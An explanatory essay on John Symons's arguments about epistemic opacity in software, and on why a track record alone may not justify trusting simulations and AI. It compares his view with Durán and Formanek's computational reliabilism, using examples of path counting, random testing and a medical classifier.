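# John Symons on epistemic opacity, reliabilism and trustworthy AI

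## What is epistemic opacity, and why does it raise a question of trust?

In the philosophy of science, a process is epistemically opaque to a person who does not know everything in it that bears on whether its result is right. Paul Humphreys (1950–2022), a philosopher at the University of Virginia, gave the term its standard definition while writing about computer simulations, whose calculations are too fast and too long for anyone to follow. John Symons, a philosopher at the University of Kansas, has written since 2014 about what this means for trust in software. With Ramón Alvarado and Jack Horner, he argues that predictive success alone does not justify trusting a computer system whose workings nobody can fully follow. Most of that work concerns scientific simulation and large-scale data analysis, though Symons has also lectured on opacity in artificial intelligence.

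Symons took his doctorate at Boston University in 2002 under the logician Jaakko Hintikka and has been a professor at Kansas since 2012. His work on software begins with "Software Intensive Science" (2014), written with Horner. *Can we trust Big Data?* (2016), written with Alvarado, extended the argument to the data analysis that companies and governments use. Symons and Horner then wrote papers on software error as a limit to inquiry (2017) and on error rates in software engineering (2019). *Epistemic Entitlements and the Practice of Computer Simulation* (2019), also with Alvarado, examined what it means to trust a simulation's results. In 2020 Symons and Horner published "Why there is no general solution to the problem of software verification" and a paper on engineering standards for epidemic models. In 2022 Symons published a paper with Alvarado on epistemic injustice and data science,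 and gave a joint talk called "When Does Explainability Matter?". His book with Horner, *Software and Certainty*, was under review late that year.

### Humphreys's two definitions

In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) answered Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss, who had argued that simulations raise few if any new philosophical problems. He argued that computers push human beings away from the centre of inquiry. Scientists now depend on methods that exceed their own abilities, but they still have to evaluate those methods. He called this the anthropocentric predicament, and opacity is the first of four issues he drew from it.

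Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person X at a time t unless X knows, at that time, all of its "epistemically relevant elements". It is essentially epistemically opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all of those elements. Humphreys's 2004 book had only the first, weaker notion.

Opacity in this sense is relative to a knower, so the same program can be opaque to the scientist who runs it and clear to the programmer who wrote it. It is also relative to a time, because people learn. An engineer who cannot follow a program on Monday may have read the code by Friday. The stronger definition mentions no time, since no amount of study would help. Because the weaker definition says "all", one relevant element that X does not know is enough to make a process opaque to X. Most of the devices that most people use are therefore opaque to them in the weaker sense,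 so this kind of opacity can hardly be alarming in itself.

"Epistemically relevant elements" is the hardest phrase to define. Humphreys gives the example of a mathematical proof in which one reader thinks a certain step is part of what justifies the theorem, while another finds it too trivial to state. He adds that what counts as relevant depends on the kind of process, and for simulations a great deal seems to count. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013), a simulation in the narrow sense is a program that works step by step through the approximate behaviour of a mathematical model, and changing the machine, programming language or compiler (the program that translates code into machine instructions) can often change the results. If so, the compiler is a relevant element along with the equations. Someone who thinks users need to know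 only that a device works, and never how, will reply that the inner steps were never relevant. Humphreys notes that philosophers have long had the same dispute about scientific instruments, but he does not settle it.

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, give an example of a process that is not opaque. Someone who understands the basic circuits of a processor writes a program in machine code that puts "hello world" on the screen. That person can give a reason for every step of the run without thinking through the inside of each circuit again, because they already know how it works. A weather forecasting system, by contrast, often combines simulations of cloud formation, water currents, temperature and so on, each at its own scale. Scientific programs commonly run to hundreds of thousands of lines, and the machine carries out far more steps than there are lines. A meteorologist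 might understand any one of those steps if somebody pointed to it, but nobody can go through them all.

Humphreys means that this is impossible in practice, not logically, since the idea of a person who checks every step of a forecast contains no contradiction. He calls it a "philosophical fantasy" to reason about computers that calculate everything instantly. Durán and Formanek, who reword his definitions in terms of access to the steps of a justification, also take the limits to be those of human action: finite time, space and minds.

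### Where the opacity comes from

The most obvious source of opacity is the speed and number of computational steps. Humphreys writes that, in practice, no person or group can reproduce or understand the computations in most simulations. Before the 1940s, theoretical science had no way to automate the path from theory to application so completely that people could no longer see parts of it.

Opacity also comes from the number of people involved. As Humphreys grants, large scientific projects were opaque to their individual members well before computers, because the work had to be divided. *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* describes an early case, the mathematical tables that Gaspard de Prony organised during the French Revolution. Each human calculator could do one small piece without knowing the rest, but a master mathematician could in principle check the whole,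 which no one can do for modern software.

Symons and Alvarado also point to the layers between what a programmer writes and what the machine does. Code passes through several stages of translation before it runs. Programmers must also replace continuous equations with finite steps that a computer can handle, and this replacement itself affects the output.

Software can also be opaque because it contains legacy code, old code that current programmers struggle to understand, perhaps because its language has fallen out of favour. The code may work well even though nobody can say exactly how. Replacing it is often too expensive, and some systems, such as flight control software, have to keep running while engineers patch them. So engineers work around the old code, and their additions may make the software even harder to understand. Humphreys mentions legacy software only briefly, as a practical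 constraint on extending models. Symons and Alvarado develop the idea that it is a source of opacity, and contrast it with a scientific instrument whose inner workings are well understood.

The last item taken from Humphreys is weak emergence, the philosopher Mark Bedau's name for patterns that nobody can find except by running the simulation. In Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, a familiar example, squares of two colours on a board follow simple rules about which neighbours they prefer, and after several rounds even mild preferences produce a fully segregated board. Weak emergence may not amount to opacity, however. Humphreys observes that the first versions of Schelling's model were worked out by hand, and whoever did so saw every step and was presumably still surprised by the outcome. A surprising pattern becomes opaque when there are too many steps to follow.

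Symons and Alvarado add path complexity to these, meaning the number of different routes execution can take through a program's conditional statements. Symons and Horner had shown that this number grows too fast for exhaustive testing.

Some of these sources of opacity support the stronger definition better than others. With enough money, a team could rewrite its legacy code and document who contributed what, so these problems seem to make a system opaque only to its present users. But no amount of money would let a person read through every step or follow every path. Symons and Alvarado's claim that computational methods are essentially opaque therefore rests mainly on scale.

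Julian Newman, whose argument Durán and Formanek discuss, argues that even large programs need not be opaque. He sees opacity as a symptom of poor software engineering, since the makers of a program with a good modular structure can find and correct their errors. Durán and Formanek answer that good engineering creates its own opacity, because programmers deliberately hide details that matter at a lower level of the system so that people working at a higher level can ignore them. This seems right, though somebody could often look up the hidden details. Symons and Alvarado reply instead that even when each module is sound, the interactions between modules create paths through the program that nobody has tested.

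### Opaque processes and black boxes

Symons and Alvarado distinguish epistemic opacity from the black box, a term people often use for a system they cannot understand. Black-box theory, which they trace to a 1963 paper by Mario Bunge, describes a system by its inputs and outputs without regard to its internal structure. Using it is a practical choice about how much one needs to know, whereas opacity concerns what someone knows or can know. In their view, every black-box problem is a case of epistemic opacity, but some opaque processes are not black boxes, and some black boxes are not essentially opaque.

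Suppose a company sells a ten-line program but keeps the code secret, so the program is a black box to its customers. If the company publishes the code, any competent programmer will understand it, so the program was never essentially opaque. The code of a large climate model may be entirely public, yet a person still won't be able to follow its runs. Publishing code removes the opacity caused by secrecy but does much less about the opacity caused by scale.

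Symons and Alvarado describe essential opacity as a feature of the systems themselves rather than a contingent limitation of particular researchers or teams. This differs slightly from Humphreys's definition, in which opacity depends on the nature of the knower, X. A being with a much faster mind might find the climate model as plain as "hello world". The two descriptions can be reconciled if X stands for human beings in general. Human limits are then fixed, so whether a process is opaque depends on the process, though opacity is still defined relative to a human knower.

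### If nobody can check the steps

It is natural to think that a person is justified in believing the result of a calculation only if someone could check it. If that is right, and most processes in computational science are essentially opaque, then nobody is justified in believing their results. Durán and Formanek compare this problem with an older one in mathematics. Mathematicians assert that every composite number has a prime factorisation, though nobody can inspect every natural number. They rely on methods such as mathematical induction to cover the cases they cannot inspect, and a sceptic can ask what justifies those methods.

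The question also matters in practice. Symons and Alvarado mention systems that calculate the security risk posed by air travellers. If we don't understand how such a system goes wrong, it is hard to tell whether it flags the right people, or even the right number of people.

Hardly anyone concludes that all simulation results are worthless. The dispute is over what warrant for believing a result can replace checking the steps. A warrant is whatever makes it right to hold a belief, whether or not the believer can state it. The literature around Symons contains three main candidates for this warrant.

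In their 2019 paper, Symons and Alvarado hold that trust in a simulation should rest on empirical evidence, good engineering practice and established theoretical principles, and that without these constraints simulation risks becoming little more than speculation. Alvarado makes a similar demand in the doctoral dissertation *Computer Simulations as Scientific Instruments* (2020), and adds that the data must be properly curated. Symons chaired the dissertation committee, and Humphreys was a member.

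Others appeal to entitlement, a warrant to accept something without evidence as long as there is no reason to doubt it. The idea is associated with Tyler Burge, among others, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Entitlement* lists as an advantage that it allows young children and animals to have warranted beliefs. Alvarado gives the example of a driver with a green light, who may assume that a car on the crossing road will stop, even though the driver knows nothing about the other car or who is in it. The entitlement lapses if the other car is moving erratically or much too fast. Symons and Alvarado deny that this kind of warrant is enough for scientific simulations.

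The remaining candidate is reliability. According to Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. The believer does not have to know how the process works, or even that it is reliable, so the theory seems well suited to opaque machines. Durán and Formanek base their account, computational reliabilism, on Goldman's theory.

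They illustrate it with an espresso machine. The passage, which they credit to Goldman alone, comes from Goldman and Olsson (2009), *Reliabilism and the Value of Knowledge*, where it served a different purpose, to answer an objection from Linda Zagzebski. She had argued that a good espresso is no better for having come from a reliable machine, and that a true belief likewise gains nothing from a reliable source. Goldman and Olsson reply that a reliable machine, if it is still available, makes the next cup more likely to be good, whereas an unreliable machine that happened to make one good cup does not. They make the same point about a car's navigation system. After getting correct directions at one fork in the road, the driver can expect correct directions at the next if the system is reliable, but not if it was right the first time by luck.

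The reply depends on several empirical regularities, including that a method that is reliable in one situation is likely to be reliable in similar ones. It also assumes the machine is already known to be reliable. Someone who has drunk one good cup, or fifty, has only a track record, which is a count of successes and failures without the reasons for them, and must still work out whether the machine is reliable.

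## Why does Symons think that past success is not enough?

Symons has two arguments against relying on a track record. The first, which he made with Horner and later with Alvarado, concerns errors in software. A program that has worked so far may contain faults that no test has reached, and nobody can say where they are. The second, from his 2019 paper with Alvarado, concerns the warrant that science needs. They argue that scientists are not entitled to accept a simulation's results merely because they have no reason to doubt them, or because earlier results turned out well.

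### Too many paths to test

At a conditional statement, a program takes one path if a condition holds and another if it does not. Symons and Horner (2014), in *Software Intensive Science*, give the example of a line that checks whether a mass is below 10 units and, if it is, jumps ahead to line 100. The lines in between run only if the mass is 10 units or more. One such statement gives two paths through the program, two give four, and three give eight. Symons and Horner estimate that real software has about one conditional statement for every ten lines, so a program of M lines has about 2^(M/10) paths.

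A program of 1,000 lines then has up to 2^100 paths, or about 1.3 × 10^30. Testing them all at a billion paths a second would take about 4 × 10^13 years, nearly 3,000 times the age of the universe. Symons and Horner assume one test a second, which is already faster than people can design tests and study the results, and calculate that the testing would take about 10^13 times the age of the universe. Programs of 100,000 lines are common in science.

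Faster machines help very little, because every ten additional lines double the work. If testing became a billion times faster, a team could cover only about 300 more lines in the same time. Symons and Horner put the practical limit at about 300 lines, which they think a team could test in five to ten years. They give 2^30 as about 10^8 when it is about 10^9, but correcting this lowers the limit by only 20 or 30 lines.

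The formula is approximate, because two statements that check the same condition give two paths instead of four, while a loop can add many more. Even testing every path would not find every error. For example, a line that divides by x is on the same path whether x is 2 or 0, but it fails only when x is 0.

This matters because untested code often contains errors. In their 2019 paper, Symons and Alvarado cite a review by Horner and Symons of studies from 1978 to 2018, which found errors in one or two of every 100 lines. At that rate, a program of 50,000 lines has 500 to 1,000 faulty ones, though some may never do visible harm. Symons and Horner also describe a study by Les Hatton of about 15 scientific programs from different fields, each at least 50,000 lines long. The programs' results were accurate to one significant digit at most. If a nuclear reactor's coolant had to stay between 500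 and 525 degrees Fahrenheit, control software with that precision could keep it only within 100 degrees of 500.

### Can a sample replace a full test?

Symons and his co-authors deny that we can judge software by testing a random sample and inferring how good the rest is, as a factory does with light bulbs. Symons and Alvarado argue that standard statistical techniques need some randomness in how errors are distributed. That is a reasonable assumption about natural systems, they say, but errors in code may have a common cause. A programmer who has misunderstood a formula, for instance, may repeat the mistake wherever the formula appears, and nobody can rule out such errors without testing everything.

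Symons and Horner add that even if the statistics did apply, the required sample would be far too large. By their formula, checking at 90% confidence whether errors follow a normal distribution takes 100^D tests, where D is the number of paths. A program with two paths needs 10,000 tests. The smallest program they count as "software intensive" has 100 million paths, so the number of tests would have 200 million digits.

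Whether these arguments succeed depends on what one wants to know. In *Reply to Angius and Primiero on Software Intensive Science*, Horner and Symons (2014) explain that characterising a distribution of errors means stating all the necessary and sufficient conditions that describe it. A modest sample could not establish those conditions. But someone who relies on a program usually wants to know how often it will fail, a much easier question.

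Suppose testers draw inputs randomly and independently, and check every result. If an input drawn this way has probability p of making the program fail, the chance that n runs all pass is (1 − p)^n. For p = 0.1% and n = 3,000, this is about 5%. So after 3,000 runs without a failure, the testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below roughly 0.1%.

This calculation does not depend on the number of paths or on where the errors are, so it holds even if all the errors are in one part of the code. Similarly, a pollster needs to pick voters at random, but a party's supporters can all live in one region. The objection that errors in code need not be randomly distributed does not apply to this method, because the randomness comes from how the testers choose the inputs.

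The method requires that future inputs come from the same distribution as the test inputs. If a program fails on one unusual kind of input, which makes up 0.05% of those drawn in testing, there is about a 22% chance that 3,000 tests will include none of those inputs. A user who works only with inputs of that kind will get a wrong answer every time, despite the program's excellent record.

The testers must also be able to recognise a wrong answer. That is easy for a program that sorts a list but hard for one that models the inside of the Sun, which, as Symons and Alvarado point out, scientists can study only indirectly. The program must also stay the same, because a patch may introduce errors that were not there when it was tested. Finally, high standards require many test runs. To show with the same confidence that a program fails less than once in a billion runs, testers need about three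 billion runs without a failure.

Symons and Horner concede that in "friendly cases" engineers can certify software for conditions identical to those of their tests. Random sampling also supports conclusions about untried inputs, provided they come from the same source as the tested ones. Outside those conditions, Symons and Horner seem to be right that past success is not enough. Their example is an airbag controller that nobody has tested above 300 miles per hour. There is no need to test it at those speeds, but nobody knows what it would do. An untested path in a pacemaker's software matters more because it might disturb the patient's heartbeat. Engineers therefore keep the software's path complexity very low, although some experimental pacemakers that people can control over the internet lack this protection.

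### Would better engineering solve the problem?

In *Epistemic opacity, confirmation holism and technical debt*, Newman (2016) argues that the poor engineering he blames for opacity builds up "technical debt", the extra work that earlier shortcuts create later. Newman does not want people to defer to simulations either. He thinks that treating computational models as superior authorities goes against principles that science and software engineering share.

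Modular design is attractive because testing modules separately takes far fewer tests. If engineers divide a 1,000-line program into ten modules of 100 lines, each module has 2^10, or 1,024, paths. Testing them all separately takes about 10,000 tests, which a computer can finish in moments. But Symons and Alvarado's reply about interactions between modules still applies, because there are still 2^100 possible combinations of paths across the ten modules.

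This reply is correct about the number of combinations, but not every combination needs testing. If a module affects the others only through a few well-defined outputs, and engineers can show that it always produces those outputs correctly, it does not matter which path it took to produce them. Problems arise when modules share data in undocumented ways or rest on incompatible assumptions. Newman and Symons could therefore agree about a well-built program but disagree about how many scientific programs are well built.

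Symons and Alvarado use climate models as evidence that integration is hard. They cite a paper for the claim that 70 years of work have improved accuracy by only about a day per decade. But that paper is about weather prediction, and forecasters regard a gain of a day per decade as a great success. If anything, the example shows that people can steadily improve a large, opaque system when they can check its predictions every day.

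Symons and Horner say that other remedies have the same weakness as modules. Engineers can write a program that runs the tests automatically, but that program is itself software and needs testing. They can add code that checks for errors, but the checks are conditional statements, so they create more paths. A careful team therefore has reason to expect some remaining errors, but it should still use these tools, which Horner and Symons say scientists use too little.

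### Is science without software any different?

Two philosophers of computing, Nicola Angius and Giuseppe Primiero, published replies to the 2014 paper. In *Computational idealizations in software intensive science* (2014), Angius accepts the original paper's main argument but doubts that the problem is peculiar to software. Angius compares the impossibility of testing every path through a program with the problem of induction, which is how a finite number of observed cases can justify a general law. Physicists, for example, cannot observe every falling body.

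Angius also pointed to methods that do find errors. Static analysers examine code without running it, and model checkers test whether a model of a program satisfies certain logical conditions. Horner and Symons agree that both work within their limits. But a static analyser cannot follow choices that depend on values known only when the program runs, and a model checker's results apply to a model of the software, which may differ from the software itself. Their answer on induction is less direct. They accept that the two kinds of science have much in common, including experimental methods, and say that the distinction they draw concerns only how heavily a science depends on software.

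A better answer may be that physical systems often respond more smoothly than software to small changes. A bridge that holds ten tonnes will almost certainly hold nine, so engineers can learn about many loads from a few tests. A program that gives the right answer for 10 may run different code for 9 and get it wrong. Past success therefore supports fewer predictions about software than about a bridge, unless someone knows the code well enough to say which inputs it treats alike. This is a difference of degree, since bridges can also fail suddenly and many programs behave smoothly over most of their range.

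Primiero (2014), in *On the ontology of the computing process*, is more sympathetic and considers the people who use software. He suggests that the reliability of software is replacing the credibility of experts, and warns that the more people trust a computational process, the less transparent its use becomes. A central question of the 2019 paper is whether a simulation can stand in for an expert.

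### Entitlement and expert witnesses

The entitlement argument for trusting simulations starts from Tyler Burge's Acceptance Principle, under which a person may accept as true whatever someone presents as true in an intelligible way, unless there are stronger reasons not to. If a child says there is no milk in the fridge, a parent can believe it without first gathering evidence that the child is honest. Burge treats memory similarly. A mathematician working through a long proof relies on memory to keep the earlier steps, and memory adds no premise to the proof. Symons and Alvarado call a source like this a transparent conveyer, because when it works properly it passes information on without altering it.

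Anouk Barberousse and Marion Vorms applied these ideas to simulations in 2014. They recognised that a simulation transforms its content much more than memory does. As Symons and Alvarado read them, they therefore compared simulations to expert testimony, arguing that although experts make mistakes, it is irrational to doubt them in general without a specific reason. Alvarado's dissertation, which covers much of the same ground as the 2019 paper, attributes a related defence to Barberousse, Vorms and Claus Beisbart, in which experts certify simulations and other people may rely on the experts' judgement.

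Symons and Alvarado answer that simulations are not transparent conveyers. In their 2019 paper, they compare replacing continuous equations with finite steps to approximating a circle with polygons. A polygon with millions of sides may look like a circle but still consists of straight lines. The computer also rounds its numbers, and modellers often adjust parameters until the output fits known data. Each of these steps can be reasonable, but each needs its own justification. Alvarado adds that a warrant for every part of a simulation is not a warrant for the whole, because programmers can make mistakes when they combine sound parts.

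This is a good reason to deny that simulations work like memory, but it does not show that they are unreliable. Mathematicians can often calculate how much error the finite steps may introduce. Someone who knows that the error is small has a warrant for the result even though the computer altered the content. But that warrant rests on evidence about the method, which is what Symons and Alvarado ask for.

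They also deny that a simulation is an expert witness. In Alvarado's example, a member of the public who hears that a hurricane is coming can reasonably believe the meteorologist, whose training and employer provide some assurance. The meteorologist cannot trust the simulation in the same way, because part of a meteorologist's job is to check whether it deserves trust. Calling the simulation an expert assumes what the meteorologist still has to establish. Alvarado accepts that an expert's certification of a simulation matters to everyone else, but argues that the expert must have had some other reason for giving it.

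Barberousse and Vorms have a similar example. A shop clerk may simply read the total from the till, but the manager has to make sure that the till works, and may in turn rely on the company that made it. Barberousse and Vorms say they deliberately left verification and validation out of their analysis because they were interested in warrants that people can hardly make explicit. They are therefore partly answering a different question from Symons and Alvarado. They ask what makes it rational to rely on a simulation in practice, while Symons and Alvarado ask what should count as establishing a scientific result.

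The remaining reply is that science has stricter norms than daily life. The 2019 paper mentions the standard that physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, used for announcing a new particle. If the particle did not exist, the chance of their seeing such data would be about 1 in 3.5 million. People don't hold their everyday judgements about milk to such a standard. Alvarado also gives the reverse case, in which someone absurdly uses scientific methods to decide whether a mango is still edible. He grants that scientists often have to take each other's word, but he thinks this gives them a practical reason to go along with a claim and does not make the claim more likely to be true.

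The contrast is probably too sharp. A physicist who demands that evidence for a new particle meet the 1 in 3.5 million threshold may still use a standard program for calculating square roots without checking it. Default trust seems acceptable for familiar parts of scientific work, where many other people would have noticed a fault, but the case for it is much weaker for a new simulation whose result nobody can check independently.

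### What should trust rest on?

Symons and Alvarado give three grounds for trust: evidence, engineering and theory. Alvarado says that scientists might supply the evidence by repeating runs, comparing the output with that of other simulations and, most importantly, comparing it with data from the world. Good engineering lets scientists assess errors. Theory gives them a reason to expect a simulation to keep working in new conditions, because the laws of physics that a model obeys do not change from one case to the next.

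Successful predictions still count as empirical evidence, and Symons and Alvarado object only to relying on them alone. It is less clear whether a simulation must have all three supports, because the 2019 paper joins them with "and", while one sentence in Alvarado's dissertation joins them with "or". Requiring all three would rule out a model with plenty of data behind it but little theory. Symons and Alvarado seem to want all three mainly where mistakes would be serious, such as in life-critical systems, large policy interventions and untested medical procedures.

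### The mechanical oracle

Symons and Alvarado use a thought experiment to argue against settling for predictive success. Alvarado tells it at length in his dissertation. In an imaginary civilisation, people ask black boxes about the future. Nobody remembers where the boxes came from. People were wary of them at first, but those who trusted them did better than the rest, and eventually almost everyone consulted them. The boxes rarely make serious mistakes about hurricanes, epidemics or the economy, but they never explain their answers, and nobody knows how they work. In time, people come to think it is unethical to ignore the boxes when making an important decision.

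Alvarado is arguing against a pragmatic view of simulation, which he associates with Christoph Hubig and Andreas Kaminski, on which trust is warranted by practical success. He argues that if predictive success is all that matters, the owners of the boxes have nothing left to ask for, but a scientist would want to know why the boxes work so well. He concludes that the owners are not doing science, however successful they are, and that a pragmatist cannot explain what they lack. In their 2019 paper, Symons and Alvarado respond similarly to the philosopher W. V. Quine, whose emphasis on prediction led him to concede that successful clairvoyance would count as science. They think that real clairvoyance would be useful and interesting, but largely beside the point of science.

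The story is a strong argument that science aims at more than prediction, but a weaker one against someone who only wants to know whether to believe the next answer. Alvarado allows that it might be irrational not to use the boxes in a crisis, and a town takes a foolish risk if it ignores a warning from a box that has been right about a thousand hurricanes. The story, however, stipulates that the boxes are accurate. People who use real software have to infer its accuracy from its record, and that record is weak evidence of how well it will predict a hurricane unlike any in its past cases.

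## How does Symons's view differ from computational reliabilism?

Symons rejects the view that a computer system deserves trust because it has usually been right, but the computational reliabilism of Juan Durán and Nico Formanek does not make that claim. Their 2018 paper lists four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable. A history of successes and failures is one of them, and they do not rank it first. They disagree with Symons about how much these sources can establish about a large program, and about whether science needs anything beyond reliability.

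### From opacity to reliability

Durán and Formanek begin with Humphreys's phrase "epistemically relevant elements". They argue that a process with such elements can be read as a justification, not only as a series of physical events. Like an argument, the justification has premises, steps and a conclusion, and the epistemically relevant elements are its steps.

A person may not know the steps because they lack access to them, for instance if the machine discards them too quickly. They may also have access but be unable to survey the steps, meaning they cannot check them all in a finite time. A complete printout of a climate simulation would give a scientist access to every step, but the scientist would not live long enough to check it. Durán and Formanek take the idea of surveying steps from Thomas Tymoczko's work on mathematical proofs.

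They define a process as opaque to someone who "doesn't have access to and can't survey" all the steps. Their discussion suggests that either failure is enough, although the "and", read strictly, requires both, which would mean that the printed simulation is not opaque.

Durán and Formanek do not think that people must survey a calculation before they can justifiably believe its result. They adapt Goldman's process reliabilism (PR), which they state in roughly this form:

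(PR) S is justified in believing p at time t if the belief results from m, where m is a reliable process.

Computational reliabilism (CR) holds that a person is justified, at a given time, in believing a claim about the results of a computer simulation if that belief results from a reliable computer simulation.

Only the meanings of p and m have changed. The proposition p may be specific, such as a predicted rise in Arctic temperatures, or general, such as the claim that the results are accurate enough for their intended use. Durán and Formanek also restate the espresso comparison for simulations. If T means that the next set of results is trustworthy, then

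P(T | the simulation is reliable) > P(T | the simulation is unreliable and was right the first time by luck).

This inequality would hold even if the two probabilities were 60% and 50%, so it doesn't set a standard by itself. The standard comes from their further requirement that a reliable simulation give trustworthy results most of the time. They need the four sources because neither the inequality nor (CR) explains how anyone can tell that a simulation meets that standard.

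### The four sources

Durán and Formanek give most weight to verification and validation. Verification includes checking the numerical algorithms, the software's behavior on a particular machine with a particular compiler, and the inputs and numerical errors of a single run. Validation involves comparing the results with measurements and working out how accurate the model will be in the conditions where people intend to use it.

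Robustness analysis compares models that differ in structure, because a result that appears in many of them is less likely to come from a peculiarity of one. Durán and Formanek's example is a study by Marco Ajelli and colleagues, who compared two simulations of an epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people, and the other subpopulations linked by travel. They agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, although the second had 5–10% more of the population affected because it assumed that people mix evenly. Durán and Formanek think this agreement is a good reason to believe that the models capture the real timing. But both simulations started from the same initial conditions, so an error in those conditions could have affected both results.

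The third source, a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations, covers the techniques used to build a simulation as well as the simulation itself. For example, engineers choosing between a ring and a star layout for a simulated network can draw on what worked in earlier projects. A new simulation can therefore gain some credibility from the record of its methods, though Durán and Formanek warn that a technique may fail in a different field.

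Experts choose the assumptions that go into a simulation and judge whether its results fall within a plausible range. Durán and Formanek consider expert knowledge weak by itself because it can be idiosyncratic, whereas verification and validation rest on mathematics. They do not try to measure these differences in strength, and the ranking can change. In climate science, they say, expertise matters more than validation because data are scarce.

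### Justifying the sources

On Goldman's theory, someone who learns from an algebra textbook that 2 + 2 = 4 is justified in believing it if algebra is reliable, whether or not anyone has shown that it is. Durán and Formanek think this theory cannot explain why scientists work so hard on verification and validation. A simulation may also depend on a faulty component. In Schelling's model of segregation, for instance, a generator meant to place the squares at random might produce a pattern.

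Durán and Formanek therefore bring back part of the JJ-principle, which Goldman left out. According to this principle, a method yields justified beliefs only if the method is itself justified. Durán and Formanek do not apply it to someone who believes the result of a reliable simulation, but they do apply it to the sources of that reliability. A researcher who thinks a verification procedure is reliable must give reasons. Those reasons may depend on other methods, which also need support, and Durán and Formanek say in a footnote that they cannot answer where this chain ends.

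The admission does little to support Symons's view, because such a regress arises for every theory of justification. The empirical evidence that he and Alvarado ask for also depends on instruments and statistical methods that somebody must vouch for. A more specific difficulty is that (CR) does not include the demand for reasons. Under (CR), a scientist with a reliable simulation is justified in believing its results even if everybody's reasons for thinking it reliable are bad. That scientist still could not defend the simulation to colleagues, and Symons is mostly concerned with what scientists can defend.

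### Comparing the two views

Symons does not seem to have answered computational reliabilism by name, and no title on Symons's publication list mentions it, so any comparison is a reconstruction. Durán and Formanek's paper appeared online on 29 October 2018 in *Minds and Machines*. Symons and Alvarado's paper followed in the same journal on 4 January 2019 and was directed at entitlement and pragmatism. Durán and Formanek cite Symons and Horner as allies who hold that people can trust software even though nobody can test every path through it.

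The two sides disagree first about what opacity threatens. Durán and Formanek think it threatens our justification for believing results, which evidence of reliability can restore even while the process stays opaque. Symons and his co-authors think opacity also hides errors, which weakens the evidence of reliability. Durán and Formanek recognise part of this problem when they say that the procedures for establishing reliability may themselves be opaque.

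The two views differ most on verification. Durán and Formanek accept that exhaustive testing is impossible but still count verification among the strongest sources of reliability because of the mathematics behind it. That mathematics often applies to the algorithm and not to the code. An analyst can prove that a method approaches the true solution of an equation as the time steps get smaller, but the proof does not rule out a wrong sign in the 100,000 lines that implement the method. Tests against known solutions will expose many such mistakes, and validation tests the code and the model together. Both provide good evidence about conditions similar to those tested. But Durán and Formanek seem to rank verification too highly for large programs used in new conditions.

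Established theory is one of Symons and Alvarado's three grounds for trust. Durán and Formanek agree that a simulation should have a basis in scientific knowledge, but say this is at best necessary and never sufficient. They also recommend robustness analysis for complex systems where fundamental theory cannot give precise enough results. Epidemics are an example, since there is no law of human contact comparable to the laws of motion. Symons and Alvarado could accept agreement between epidemic models as evidence, but without an established theory they would have less reason to expect the models to work in a new kind of outbreak. Durán and Formanek add that scientific knowledge now depends partly on simulations, so in some fields it may be impossible to support a simulation with a theory that doesn't itself depend on simulations.

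Finally, Symons and Alvarado hold science to stricter norms than daily life, while Durán and Formanek look to what scientists and engineers already do. *From understanding to justifying* (2024), which applies computational reliabilism to forensic evidence, allows for occasional errors and even low predictive accuracy if the algorithm is reliable overall. That is hard to accept where a single mistake could be disastrous. Humphreys raised this problem of "statistically insignificant but serious errors", and in 2025 Durán proposed conditions meant to prevent them.

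### A classifier in a new hospital

In an invented example, a classifier labels medical scans as showing a disease or not, and nobody can follow how it does so. It has been right in 950 of 1,000 past cases at one hospital, and a second hospital with different scanners now wants to use it. Symons's papers on software error do not discuss machine learning, so applying his view to this example extends it.

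If the 1,000 cases were a random sample of the first hospital's patients, the classifier's accuracy there is probably between 93% and 96%. But if 900 of those patients were healthy and 100 were ill, the classifier could have been right about every healthy patient and missed half of the ill ones. The record is also little evidence of how accurate the classifier would be on the new scanners. It might have learned to recognise marks that the first hospital's machines leave on an image, for example if that hospital scanned most of its sickest patients on one machine.

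Durán and Formanek would not trust the classifier at the second hospital on its past successes alone, because validation has to cover the intended use. They would want the hospital to compare the classifier's labels with confirmed diagnoses of its own patients. They could also ask how similar classifiers had performed on new scanners, and whether radiologists find the results plausible. Symons and Alvarado would want the same comparison, along with a reason to think that the classifier responds to signs of the disease. Counting paths would not help much, since a typical neural network does nearly the same arithmetic for every image. The difficulty is that nobody has specified what the learned numbers in that arithmetic should be.

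A reliabilist also has to decide which cases to include when measuring reliability, a question that Stefan Buijsman examines for machine-learning algorithms. The classifier might classify 95% of the first hospital's scans correctly but only 70% of scans nationally. (CR) does not specify which figure matters to a doctor at the second hospital.

Suppose the second hospital tests the classifier on 300 of its patients and it diagnoses 285 correctly. Its accuracy there is then probably between 92% and 97%. If the other sources also supported the classifier, Durán and Formanek could conclude that doctors are justified in believing its diagnoses. Symons and Alvarado might let doctors use it as evidence, but they would say that nobody yet has a reason to expect it to stay accurate after another change of scanner. The reliabilist can answer that the hospital should repeat the test after every change,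 which works as long as the hospital notices the changes that matter.

### Medical AI and its critics

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, applied computational reliabilism to medicine. They imagine a system that calculates doses of chemotherapy, and argue that doctors can trust the doses if the system is reliable, even though nobody can follow its calculations. They emphasise expert knowledge more than the 2018 paper did, because medicine depends heavily on expert judgement. They also accept that reliability varies from place to place. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommends cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at a cancer centre in New York and a hospital in Copenhagen.

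Durán and Jongsma add that a trustworthy result does not settle what a doctor should do. If an algorithm detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby, two doctors who are both trying to put safety first may act differently. One may give antibiotics immediately, while the other waits for symptoms to avoid needless side effects.

Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, object that an algorithm can stop being reliable. They imagine one that correctly diagnoses serious cancer in doubtful cases when the patient lives near a toxic factory. If the factory closes and the local risk disappears, the algorithm will exaggerate how serious the cancers are, and patients may have unnecessary surgery. Such overtreatment is hard to detect because nobody sees what would have happened without the operation. Véliz and colleagues conclude that only randomised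 trials could reveal it, not Durán and Jongsma's indicators of reliability.

This is close to Symons's concern, because the algorithm's success depends on a condition that nobody is monitoring. But a reliabilist can count a randomised trial as validation, and a trial that ended before the factory closed would not have revealed the problem either. Knowing that the algorithm relied on patients' addresses would have been more useful.

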